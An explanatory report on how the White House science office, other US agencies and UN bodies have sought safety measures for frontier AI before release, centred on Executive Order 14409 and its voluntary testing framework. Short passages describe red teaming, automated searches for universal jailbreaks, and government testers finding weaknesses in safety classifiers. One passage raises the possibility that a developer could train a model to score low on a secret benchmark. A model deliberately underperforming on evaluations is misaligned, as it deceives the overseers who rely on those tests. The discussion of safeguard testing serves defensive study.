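# How the White House science office and United Nations bodies have sought safety measures for frontier AI before release

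## What is a safety measure before release, and who can ask for one?

In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners before any wider release. The Axios article *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch.

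A safety measure before release is a step to find or reduce the dangers of an AI model before outside customers can use it. A developer may take such a step on its own account, or because a government asks or orders it to. The subject mostly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Officials worry about people misusing such models to break into computer systems or to make biological or chemical weapons, and these are the risks on which the US government's own testing centre concentrates, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the centre's parent body.)

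Similar safety measures can differ in legal force. In June 2026, OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 in response to a government request, without a legal order. That same month, its rival Anthropic took its Mythos and Fable models off the market because a legal order from the Commerce Department had banned foreigners from using them, as Axios recounted in *Scoop* (2026).

### From training to general release

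A developer first trains a model by adjusting its parameters, the very large set of numbers that determine its output, until it handles text and code well. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Governments are seldom involved in training. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes a limited exception. It provides for a voluntary framework in which developers can ask the government whether a model still under development is a "covered frontier model", a designation for models with advanced cyber abilities.

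A developer's own staff may use a model long before customers see it. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. They separate it from development because the system is already doing useful work. Models often run with fewer safeguards at this stage. Companies use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for research, and may let a model read private code or start training runs. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) prefer a wider definition that covers any model doing privileged work inside a laboratory, even if outsiders can use it too. One of their examples is Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used the model widely late in its development,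 and that those using the preview version reported an average fourfold gain in productivity.

Regulators see little of how companies use models internally before release. Users complain about models that companies sell, and researchers publish analyses of them, but Kwon and Casper argue that outsiders learn only what a company chooses to disclose about a model it keeps in-house. To narrow this gap, California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. The states do not receive the test data behind these summaries, and Charnock and colleagues add that California's law does not specify what a developer should disclose about its internal deployments. A federal bill from the same year, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would not cover internal use, because enforcement would begin only when a company releases a system externally.

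Outside testing usually follows. The developer gives access to people who do not work for it, such as hired specialists or government staff. Much of their work is red teaming, in which testers attack a model as a hostile user would. The main US government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Under earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST was to receive major new models before and after their public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May 2026 the department announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Executive Order 14409 adds a window of up to 30 days for government access before the developer gives a covered model to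 "other trusted partners", so the window can close well before the public launch.

A trusted partner is an organisation that gets a model before the general public does. In a staged release, the developer starts with trusted partners and widens access later. OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 and promised general availability "in the coming weeks" (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). A government can influence which partners get access, or test the model further during the preview, so testing and release can overlap. OpenAI kept testing during the preview, and it set the wide release for 9 July only after CAISI had run additional tests.

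Once a model is generally released, anyone who accepts the developer's terms can use it. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can still tighten safeguards or cut off access, and a government can try to make it do so. Neither is possible with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and run them. No later order can recall those copies, so a measure must come before release to affect all of them.

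### Kinds of measure

Early government access lets officials use a model before others do. It is the most modest measure because it doesn't require any change to the model. It is useful mainly because it allows capability tests, which examine what someone could do by misusing the model. OpenAI ran such tests itself on GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the series. The model found bugs in the web browsers Chromium and Firefox and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI concluded that Sol did not cross the company's "Cyber Critical" threshold.

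A threshold of this kind determines what decision follows from a test result, so it matters who sets it. OpenAI sets its own, while under Trump's order the director of the National Security Agency makes the determination for covered frontier models, using a classified benchmark. The agencies decide how much of the assessments developers may see.

Safeguards are the technical and organisational measures a developer adds to prevent misuse or harmful behaviour. OpenAI used several layers of them for GPT-5.6. It trained the model to refuse prohibited requests and ran classifiers, programs that check text, on each answer as the model produced it. In higher-risk cases, the system could pause an answer while a larger model reviewed the conversation. Flagged activity could also lead to a review of the whole account.

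Testing a safeguard differs from testing a capability because the tester wants to know whether an attacker can get past the model's protections, regardless of how dangerous the model is. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated attacks to look for universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's protections across many different prompts. Government testers have also found some. Anthropic and OpenAI gave CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, access to non-public versions of their classifiers, and Charnock and colleagues report that the companies used the weaknesses these testers found to strengthen their safeguards. This is fairly good evidence that testing before release can lead companies to change a product.

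A developer can also leave the model unchanged and restrict who can use it, either by naming trusted partners or by excluding a class of people, such as foreign nationals. This is quick and doesn't require agreement on exactly how dangerous the model is, but it also shuts out people who would put the model to good use. OpenAI complied but objected that such a process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders, among others.

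Outside auditors examine whether a company has safety rules and follows them, more than they examine the model itself. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Unless an audit is tied to a launch date, a company can release several models while the audit is under way.

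Incident reports belong in this list even though a developer files them after something has gone wrong, because that can happen during internal deployment, months before launch. A prompt report then gives officials a warning they would not otherwise get. According to Kwon and Casper, California's law allows 15 days for such a report and New York's allows 72 hours.

Approval before release, also called licensing or preclearance, is the strictest measure. A developer that has given access, run tests and written its reports can still launch despite an official's doubts, but one that needs a licence has to wait for a decision. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets out graded criteria for the capacity to control AI deployment. These cover approval and licensing alongside filing, a lighter duty under which a developer notifies the authorities and, at least on paper, need not wait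 for their consent. They also cover arrangements to suspend or withdraw a system, and records of actual intervention. Such records are useful because a power that officials have never used is hard to assess.

### What binds a developer, and who can bind it

The two offices that approached OpenAI in June can ask for a safety measure but cannot order one. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and technology, and giving that advice is the primary function of its director, currently Michael Kratsios, under the U.S. Code's *Director; Associate Directors*. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021 created the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), whose head is the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity policy, according to the White House's *Office of the National Cyber Director*. The national cyber director has many statutory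 duties, but all of them involve advising or coordinating, according to Lawfare's *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight*.

Refusing a request from either office therefore carries no penalty. A White House official made this point when GPT-5.6 went to general release: "No such permission is required or granted." A company may still hesitate to refuse, because other parts of the administration have coercive powers. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, suggested that members consider how the action against Anthropic might affect companies' compliance with the voluntary scheme.

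A voluntary commitment is a company's promise, usually made before any particular model is in dispute. CAISI depends on such commitments. It was founded as the AI Safety Institute, and since autumn 2026 its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads the government's unclassified evaluations. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's agency for electronic intelligence, handles the classified evaluations under Executive Order 14409. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether anyone is keeping a commitment if they cannot read it. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 without publishing it.

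The government has more leverage where it is paying. An agency can make safety a condition of a grant or a purchase. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 comes close to this by directing national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Such a condition binds a developer only as a supplier, so a company that does not want the contract can still release its model.

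The Commerce Department can go further because it administers export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. An export control directive is not a safety rule, and its terms leave Americans free to use the model. The order to Anthropic had a much broader effect. Fortune (2026) reported that the company disputed the order but had to take the models offline.

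Congress could require a licence but has not. Trump's order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A statute can require less than a licence, as the state reporting laws do. One House bill, H.R. 6356, would require evaluation of certain models before deployment.

United Nations bodies address governments, not companies. The General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has a vote, can recommend AI measures to its members. It has also created a scientific panel to assess the evidence and a Global Dialogue in which governments and others discuss AI governance. The Security Council has 15 members and can make decisions that bind every member state under the UN Charter, but its responsibility is international peace and security. The Secretary-General heads the UN's staff and can propose measures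 and convene meetings, but cannot order governments to act. A treaty negotiated at the UN or elsewhere binds only the states that join it. In all these cases, a developer would ordinarily be affected only after a national government had turned the text into domestic rules.

| Body | Instrument | Legal force for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| OSTP and ONCD | Advice to the president; requests to companies | None |
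| CAISI | Testing agreements | Voluntary commitment |
| NSA | Classified benchmark; designation of covered frontier models | No duty to submit a model |
| Federal agencies as buyers or funders | Terms of a contract or grant | Binding on those who take the money |
| Commerce Department | Export control directive | Binding |
| Congress | Statute, which could include a licence | Binding if enacted; no licence exists |
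| California and New York | Laws on risk summaries and incident reports | Binding on the developers they cover |
| UN General Assembly | Resolution | Recommendation to states |
| UN Security Council | Decision under the Charter | Can bind states; reaches companies through national law |
| UN Secretary-General | Reports and proposals | None |
| States that join a treaty | Treaty | Binds those states; reaches companies through national law |

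Within the US government, advising and testing have become less clearly separated than these formal powers suggest. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to manage CAISI jointly with him. By October 2026 the administration was also planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

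## What can the White House science office do, and what did it ask for before 2026?

OSTP has no general power to make rules for companies, but it can coordinate federal agencies and draft policy for others to carry out. Before 2026, it took part in several attempts to have AI systems tested before release. It also wrote a framework for makers of synthetic DNA, which led private firms to declare publicly that they followed it.

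### What the 1976 act allows

Presidents once arranged scientific advice as they pleased, and Richard Nixon abolished the White House's science advisory structure. Congress responded in 1976 with an act that created OSTP and made the advisory function permanent, as Blevins explains in *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2023), a report for the Congressional Research Service.

The director's duties under the act are to advise, evaluate and assist. The closest thing to a managerial duty in the codified text, govinfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, is helping the president with "general leadership and coordination" of federal research programmes. None of the listed functions lets the director issue a regulation, inspect a company or impose a fine. The president may assign the director other functions, but he can only pass on powers he holds. To bind AI companies,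 the White House therefore has to find a statute, which may well put a department in charge.

Coordination gives OSTP more influence than the word suggests, mainly through the budget process. Each year OSTP and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget, send agencies a joint memorandum on research priorities. OSTP advises agencies as they draft their budget requests, then helps OMB review them. The president, the OMB director and the Cabinet make the final decisions. Blevins adds that OSTP helps settle disputes between agencies over who is responsible for what.

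The office received about $8 million for fiscal year 2026, enough for an estimated 33 full-time positions, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). By comparison, the administration has requested $27 million for CAISI alone for fiscal year 2027. OSTP has long added to its staff by borrowing employees from other agencies, which keep paying them, and by taking on fellows, who are often paid by outside bodies such as academic societies and foundations. Blevins cites a staff list from October 2022 with 136 names, when the office's own budget paid for a few dozen. An office this small can write a testing policy, but it needs an agency such as CAISI to run the tests.

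### The director's second post

Michael Kratsios is OSTP director, a post that Congress created and that requires Senate confirmation. He is also Assistant to the President for Science and Technology (APST), a position on the president's staff that needs no confirmation. The president may give both posts to one person, split them or leave the APST post empty, and Congress cannot compel him to combine them. According to Blevins, the two were separate under George W. Bush and in Trump's first term.

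The second post gives its holder status and access to the president, including the chance to advise him confidentially, but it adds no legal power over companies. The holder also manages the National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet-level body that coordinates science policy across the government. OSTP staff lead or help lead most of the council's committees.

Several of Trump's main AI orders give tasks to the APST without mentioning OSTP. These include Executive Order 14179 of January 2025, which set the course of his AI policy, and Executive Order 14409, according to the Congressional Research Service. But two orders of July 2025, one on data centres and one on AI exports, name the OSTP director, according to their texts on CustomsMobile.

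The orders do not explain why one names the APST and the other names the OSTP director, but their wording suggests a reason. Executive Order 14179 assigned work to a group of White House advisers, including the national security adviser, and the APST is also a White House adviser. The export order puts the Commerce Secretary in charge, in consultation with the heads of other departments and offices, so it made sense to name the OSTP director, who heads an office. Timing may also have mattered. Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on 23 January 2025, two months before the Senate confirmed Kratsios as OSTP director, but a president can fill the APST post at once.

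The choice of title could affect how far Congress can question its holder. Past administrations have argued that close presidential advisers are immune from compelled testimony. Blevins notes that congressional committees and the only court to address that argument directly have rejected it. In practice, Congress can approach Kratsios as director, and the House Science Committee listed him under that title as the witness for its July 2026 budget hearing.

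### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

OSTP itself wrote the earliest of these measures, the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which sets out five principles for automated systems. Three OSTP officials, Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022), announced it in October 2022. The first principle, described in the White House's *Safe and Effective Systems*, was that developers should test a system extensively before deploying it.

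OSTP said such testing should take place under conditions as close as possible to real use, and that a new setting may call for a new test. The developer should compare the system with the procedure it would replace, which may be a person doing the job. The outcomes should include "the possibility of not deploying the system". Independent evaluators, such as researchers, journalists and auditors, should get timely access to the version that is ready for deployment, and that access should not be revoked without a reasonable and verified justification. OSTP also wanted evaluators' results made public whenever possible.

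These standards are in some ways stricter than anything the government asked of frontier developers in 2026. But OSTP had different systems in mind, such as a model for predicting sepsis in hospital patients that performed worse than its designer had claimed, and delivery-van cameras that marked drivers down when other cars cut them off. Each of those systems has one job, so a tester knows what counts as failure, whereas a general-purpose model has no single intended use to test against. OSTP published the Blueprint several weeks before ChatGPT's launch made general-purpose models widely known.

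The Blueprint had no legal force. The CHRO Association's *White House Issues “Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights”* (2022) quotes the document's description of itself as "non-binding" and not US government policy. The association, which represents heads of personnel, thought the government was treading "(very) lightly" and had stepped back from its original plan. Winters (2022) was more hopeful in *AI Bill of Rights Provides Actionable Instructions for Companies, Agencies, and Legislators*, but he also quoted the notice that the Blueprint creates no right enforceable in court.

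Some of the Blueprint later became binding on federal agencies. In 2023, President Biden told OMB to draw on it when setting minimum practices for agencies' use of AI, and OMB did so in a March 2024 memorandum. Executive Order 14179 gave OMB 60 days to revise that memorandum. The April 2025 replacement still required agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deploying it. Neither memorandum applied to companies releasing models to the public.

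### The commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023, Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made voluntary commitments on AI safety. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in 2024.

In the first commitment, the companies promised that their own staff and outsiders would attack new models before release to find dangerous behaviour, with attention to biological, chemical and cyber risks. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and each other, protect their models' parameters from theft, and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. Most of these promises applied only to models more powerful than the best ones of the day, so the companies did not have to re-examine products already on sale.

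The commitments were a White House initiative, not an OSTP document like the Blueprint. They gave no agency the job of checking whether companies kept them and set no penalty for a breach. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so breaking a public promise might have carried some legal risk under consumer law.

The companies said the commitments would last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Congress has passed no such regulation, and the commitments were not in an order that Trump could revoke, so they have never formally ended. Their practical value depends on whether a company still considers itself bound by them.

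### Executive Order 14110

Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 went further by putting a legal duty on developers. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, including a power to demand information from companies. Biden told the Commerce Department to use that power on firms training or planning to train the most capable models.

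A developer had to report its training plans, how it was protecting the model's parameters, and the results of its red-team tests. Until Commerce settled on a better definition, this requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations such as additions and multiplications). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

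Using the amount of computation as the trigger meant officials could learn of a model months before anyone could test it, because developers can estimate that amount before training begins. Computation is a rough guide to danger, however, since a better training method can produce the same abilities with less of it. Companies also only had to report, so a company could still release a model after submitting alarming test results.

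In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had begun to compel such reports. That September the department proposed a rule requiring them quarterly, but it had not finalised the rule when Biden left office. Critics objected that Congress had not written the Defense Production Act to oversee software. Nobody tested that objection in court before the order ended.

Commerce ran the reporting scheme, and OSTP had no part in running it. The White House deputy chief of staff for policy chaired the council that oversaw the order as a whole, and the OSTP director was one of its many members. OSTP's main task on dangerous uses of AI was the framework on synthetic DNA.

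Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told the APST (the post that Kratsios holds), his special adviser for AI and crypto and the national security adviser to review everything that agencies had done under it. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any measure that the review found to be an obstacle to American "AI dominance", as far as the law allowed. Until they had done so, the APST and the agency heads were to grant whatever exemptions they could. Even so, the Congressional Research Service finds that certain tasks in the later Executive Order 14409 resemble those in Biden's revoked order, although the emphasis has moved from safety towards security.

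### The AI Action Plan

Executive Order 14179 also gave the same three advisers 180 days to write an action plan, and the White House published it on 23 July 2025. OSTP's director was one of its lead authors because of his other post.

Most of the plan was about speeding up growth through fewer regulations, more data centres and more exports. It encouraged developers to release open-weight models. On frontier risks, it recommended that CAISI work with developers to evaluate the most capable systems for dangers to national security. It contained no request for any company to delay a release or submit a model for approval.

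A plan like this directs agencies, not companies, so its effect depends on later orders and budgets. Trump signed the orders on data centres and AI exports the day the plan came out. The administration later cited the plan when it requested another $16 million for CAISI for fiscal year 2027, according to the House Science Committee's charter for the July 2026 hearing. The plan also covered synthetic DNA, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, notes that OSTP and OMB included the subject in their joint memorandum on research priorities for 2027.

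### How OSTP reached DNA suppliers through federal grants

Biologists routinely order DNA from companies that build it to a sequence the customer sends in, and some laboratories now make their own with a benchtop synthesiser. Somebody could order the genes of a deadly virus. Screening is meant to prevent this by checking each sequence against those of known pathogens and toxins, and checking who the customer is. AI makes screening harder because models can design proteins that work like dangerous ones but have different sequences, which a simple comparison may miss.

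The US government first published guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010, as a voluntary best practice, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). Biden's Executive Order 14110 made screening a condition of federal funding. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) followed on 29 April. OSTP presented it as a way to "encourage" suppliers to screen, but it could not order them to.

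The framework reached suppliers indirectly. Biden told the agencies that fund life sciences research to make compliance a term of their grants. Scientists who accepted a grant could then buy synthetic DNA or a benchtop synthesiser only from a supplier that followed the framework, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. A supplier could ignore OSTP, but it would lose those scientists as customers. That was a serious loss for many suppliers, because the agencies included the National Science Foundation and the departments of defence, agriculture and energy.

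Suppliers responded by publishing statements of compliance. In its *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework*, the company Molecular Assemblies notes that recipients of federal research funding must buy from firms that adhere to the framework, and declares that it complies. Eurofins Genomics, a larger supplier, published a similar statement in its *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance*. These statements are good evidence that the incentive worked on companies that OSTP could not regulate, but weaker evidence that the companies screen well, because each was vouching for itself.

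Grantees could expect to come under the framework from 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Only nine days later, on 5 May, Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety of biological research, which told OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. OSTP missed the deadline. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to Kratsios that more than 400 days had passed, and asked what further statutory authority OSTP needed from Congress.

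The replacement, a new national policy, came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. According to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, NIST will write the screening standards and verify the services that screen orders, so suppliers will no longer vouch for themselves. The health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers. Suppliers must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) through a verified service, confirm the customer's identity, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

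The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes two further changes in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* New benchtop synthesisers may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, apart from limited offline use. A grantee that breaks the rules can now lose its funding at once and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

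*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of an article in the journal *Science*, reports that biosecurity experts welcomed the change but found several gaps. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that an attacker could order many fragments shorter than 50 units from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use, and that someone could alter a pathogen without ordering its DNA from scratch.

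The most basic gap is that a rule that works through grants does not reach privately funded laboratories, so a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. Esvelt hopes the policy will push suppliers to screen all their customers. NTI accepts that some may do so, but points out that nothing requires them to and that a later administration could rewrite the policy.

The same method would probably be less effective for frontier AI. Federal grants pay for much of the research that uses synthetic DNA, while AI developers sell mostly to private customers and raise money from investors. OSTP could help write a condition that grantees use only models tested before release, but a developer could give up grantees as customers far more easily than a DNA supplier could.

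Congress would have to pass a law to close the gap for DNA. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) urged OSTP to ask Congress for clearer authority over suppliers outside federally funded research. Bills in both chambers, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, now address the subject. In June 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter, the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), asking Congress to make screening compulsory. Leaders of American DNA synthesis companies, which would have to do the screening, also signed it.

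## What does the June 2026 executive order ask developers to do before release?

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites frontier developers to show the government certain models before release. These developers do not depend on federal grants, so the White House could not use grants to gain this access. Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to produce a classified test of cyber abilities and a voluntary arrangement for showing the government any model that reaches a certain level. The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability.

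Section 3 of the order does not formally require developers to do anything. In the Federal Register text, "shall" applies to three cabinet secretaries, while developers "would be able to" take part if they wish.

### The classified benchmark

The benchmark, a set of tasks on which testers score models, must measure "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies must also decide the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Three departments share the work: the Treasury; the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), acting through the NSA; and Homeland Security, acting through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They must consult the National Cyber Director, the APST and the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST.

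The order does not explain why the benchmark is classified. One likely reason is that a collection of hard hacking problems could help attackers. Another is that a developer who knew the problems could train a model to do well or badly on them. But secrecy means a developer may not know how close its model is to the threshold.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the fact sheet issued with the order, describes a process "against which industry may assess their models", which suggests that developers would run the test themselves. The order itself provides only that agencies will share their assessments "as appropriate".

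Biden's revoked order selected models by the amount of computation used to train them. A benchmark measures what a model can do, but only once there is a model to test. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls benchmarking a sturdier foundation for reviewing models than Biden's order provided.

### Who designates a model

The order directs the agencies to "determine the threshold" and then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, which could mean setting the threshold, deciding about a particular model, or both. Most accounts say the director designates individual models. The difference may not matter much in practice, because whoever sets the threshold decides most cases.

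Before deciding which models the test covers, the NSA director must consult the National Cyber Director, the APST, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. The list omits the Commerce Department, so NIST, a Commerce agency that helps to design the test, has no guaranteed say in the decision. The agencies must consult Kratsios, as APST, at both stages, but he cannot overrule the NSA.

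### Early access and trusted partners

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access to the model and work with officials to select the trusted partners who will use it next.

Government access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and disclosure. These conditions mainly protect the developer. A frontier model is a valuable trade secret, and one that is good at hacking would be dangerous in the hands of a thief or a disloyal official.

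The stated purpose of choosing partners jointly is to "promote secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A model that finds software flaws is as useful to attackers as to a bank's security staff, but if the bank gets it first, it has some time to fix the flaws. Section 2 of the order follows the same reasoning in directing CISA to help state authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate".

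Section 2 also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. The White House launched it on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE, according to *Complaint* (2026), a court filing by Protect Democracy, a non-profit suing for government records. The filing adds that companies' willingness to share information with GOLD EAGLE depends on liability protections in a 2015 law, which Congress has had to keep extending.

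The order gives no criteria for choosing partners, which matters because early access to a powerful model is also a commercial advantage.

### What the 30 days run up to

In the Federal Register text, the government's 30 days of early access run up to the planned release to "other trusted partners", not to the public. The word "other" implies that the government is a trusted partner too. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, instead counts the 30 days back from public release, and the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) counts them back from when a model is "released more broadly".

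Protect Democracy gives the correct end point for the government's access but calls that access "exclusive", a word that does not appear in the order. The order does not stop developers from letting hired testers use the model during the same weeks.

Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer five. The developer also sets the date from which the days are counted back. The order doesn't set a deadline for the government to decide whether a model is covered, limit how long the partner stage lasts, or address the public launch. A developer could not enforce the maximum in court, because under section 5 the order creates no right enforceable against the United States.

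### The clause on licensing

Under section 3(c), "nothing in this section" authorises mandatory licensing. The fact sheet gives this clause a bullet point of its own.

The clause limits the government less than it seems to. Just Security, a law and policy site, points out that Trump could not lawfully have imposed a permit system without authorization from Congress. The clause also limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal authority, including the Commerce Department's power over exports, which the department used against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

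### The draft that Trump refused to sign

ONCD led the early discussions. In late April it held one meeting with technology and security companies and another with trade groups, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). It was then discussing a plan that would have required the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI models used by federal, state and local governments.

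By mid-May the plan had become a voluntary review before release. ONCD briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Reflection AI and others on 19 May, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). The White House invited leading AI executives to watch Trump sign the order on 21 May, but he called off the signing hours beforehand.

BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, says the withdrawal reportedly came after David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, raised concerns. *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, links the withdrawal to worries about American competitiveness, since a long review would hold back American models while foreign rivals, especially in China, kept releasing theirs.

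Gizmodo obtained a leaked draft of the order and reported that it would have let the government have a model for up to 90 days, and that it already stressed that the scheme was voluntary. The draft was stricter than the signed order mainly in the length of that period. According to BGR, some in the industry had wanted 14 days, and Trump settled on 30. The only other notable difference BGR found was that the draft had the agencies consult the director of NIST directly, while the signed order has them go through the Commerce Secretary.

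Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the result a "minor win" for the technology industry. In his view, Sacks may have succeeded in delaying the order, but he ultimately lost when Trump signed practically the same document. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, also found the signed order nearly identical to the shelved one.

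Cooksey is right that the structure survived, but he may understate how much the shorter period matters. Leading developers release new models every few weeks or months, so if one of them had used the full 90 days, its model could have been out of date before the first partner saw it.

### An invented model's calendar

Suppose a developer called Larch has almost finished Heron, a closed model that is very good at finding software flaws. Larch wants to give Heron to partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 29 March. If it uses everything the order offers, its calendar might look like this:

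| Date | What happens | What the order provides |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | Larch asks whether Heron is covered | Larch need not ask; officials have no deadline to answer |
| 25 January | The NSA director decides that it is | The threshold is classified; Larch may not see the full assessment |
| 30 January | Government access begins | This is 30 days before the planned partner release |
| February | Officials test Heron; Larch and the government choose partners | The order has no criteria for partners |
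| 1 March | Partners start using Heron | The 30-day period ends |
| 29 March | Larch releases Heron to the public | The order has no rule for this step |

The government gets Heron 58 days before the public. If the 30 days ended at public release instead, officials would not get it until 27 February, two days before the partners. They would have almost no time to help choose the partners or to test the model before banks and utilities began using it. Under the May draft, government access could have begun on 1 December, before Larch had finished the model.

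In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the law firm Skadden advises developers to allow for up to 30 days in their release timelines. Larch would need more than 30 days, because it waited three weeks to learn whether Heron was covered, and that wait could have been longer.

Suppose that on 24 February officials discover that Heron can break into a power company's network without help. They can ask Larch to wait, but section 3 gives them no power to require it. Larch might agree because it shares their worry, or because it fears what the Commerce Department could do. If Larch had never asked about Heron in January, section 3 would not have required it to show the model to anyone.

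### The framework of August 2026

The order's 60-day deadline passed on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official said that the framework "was complete by the deadline", but would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Many people had expected to read the framework because the order classifies only the benchmark. The official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

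On 4 August, White House staff went through the text with invited companies, which included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms, according to Forlini. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies agreed to the arrangement. They could not take the document home, and Axios later reported that the White House had not let them scan or photograph it, so even the participants were relying largely on memory.

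Outsiders know about the contents from people who attended or heard about these meetings. Axios, which has published the fullest account, reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. In September, one source told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model.

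This differs greatly from the order, which covers a model if it reaches a measured threshold of cyber ability. "National security risks" could also include help with biological weapons, for example. It is not publicly known how the two definitions fit together. The classified threshold may determine exactly which models are covered, with the framework only indicating which companies should come forward.

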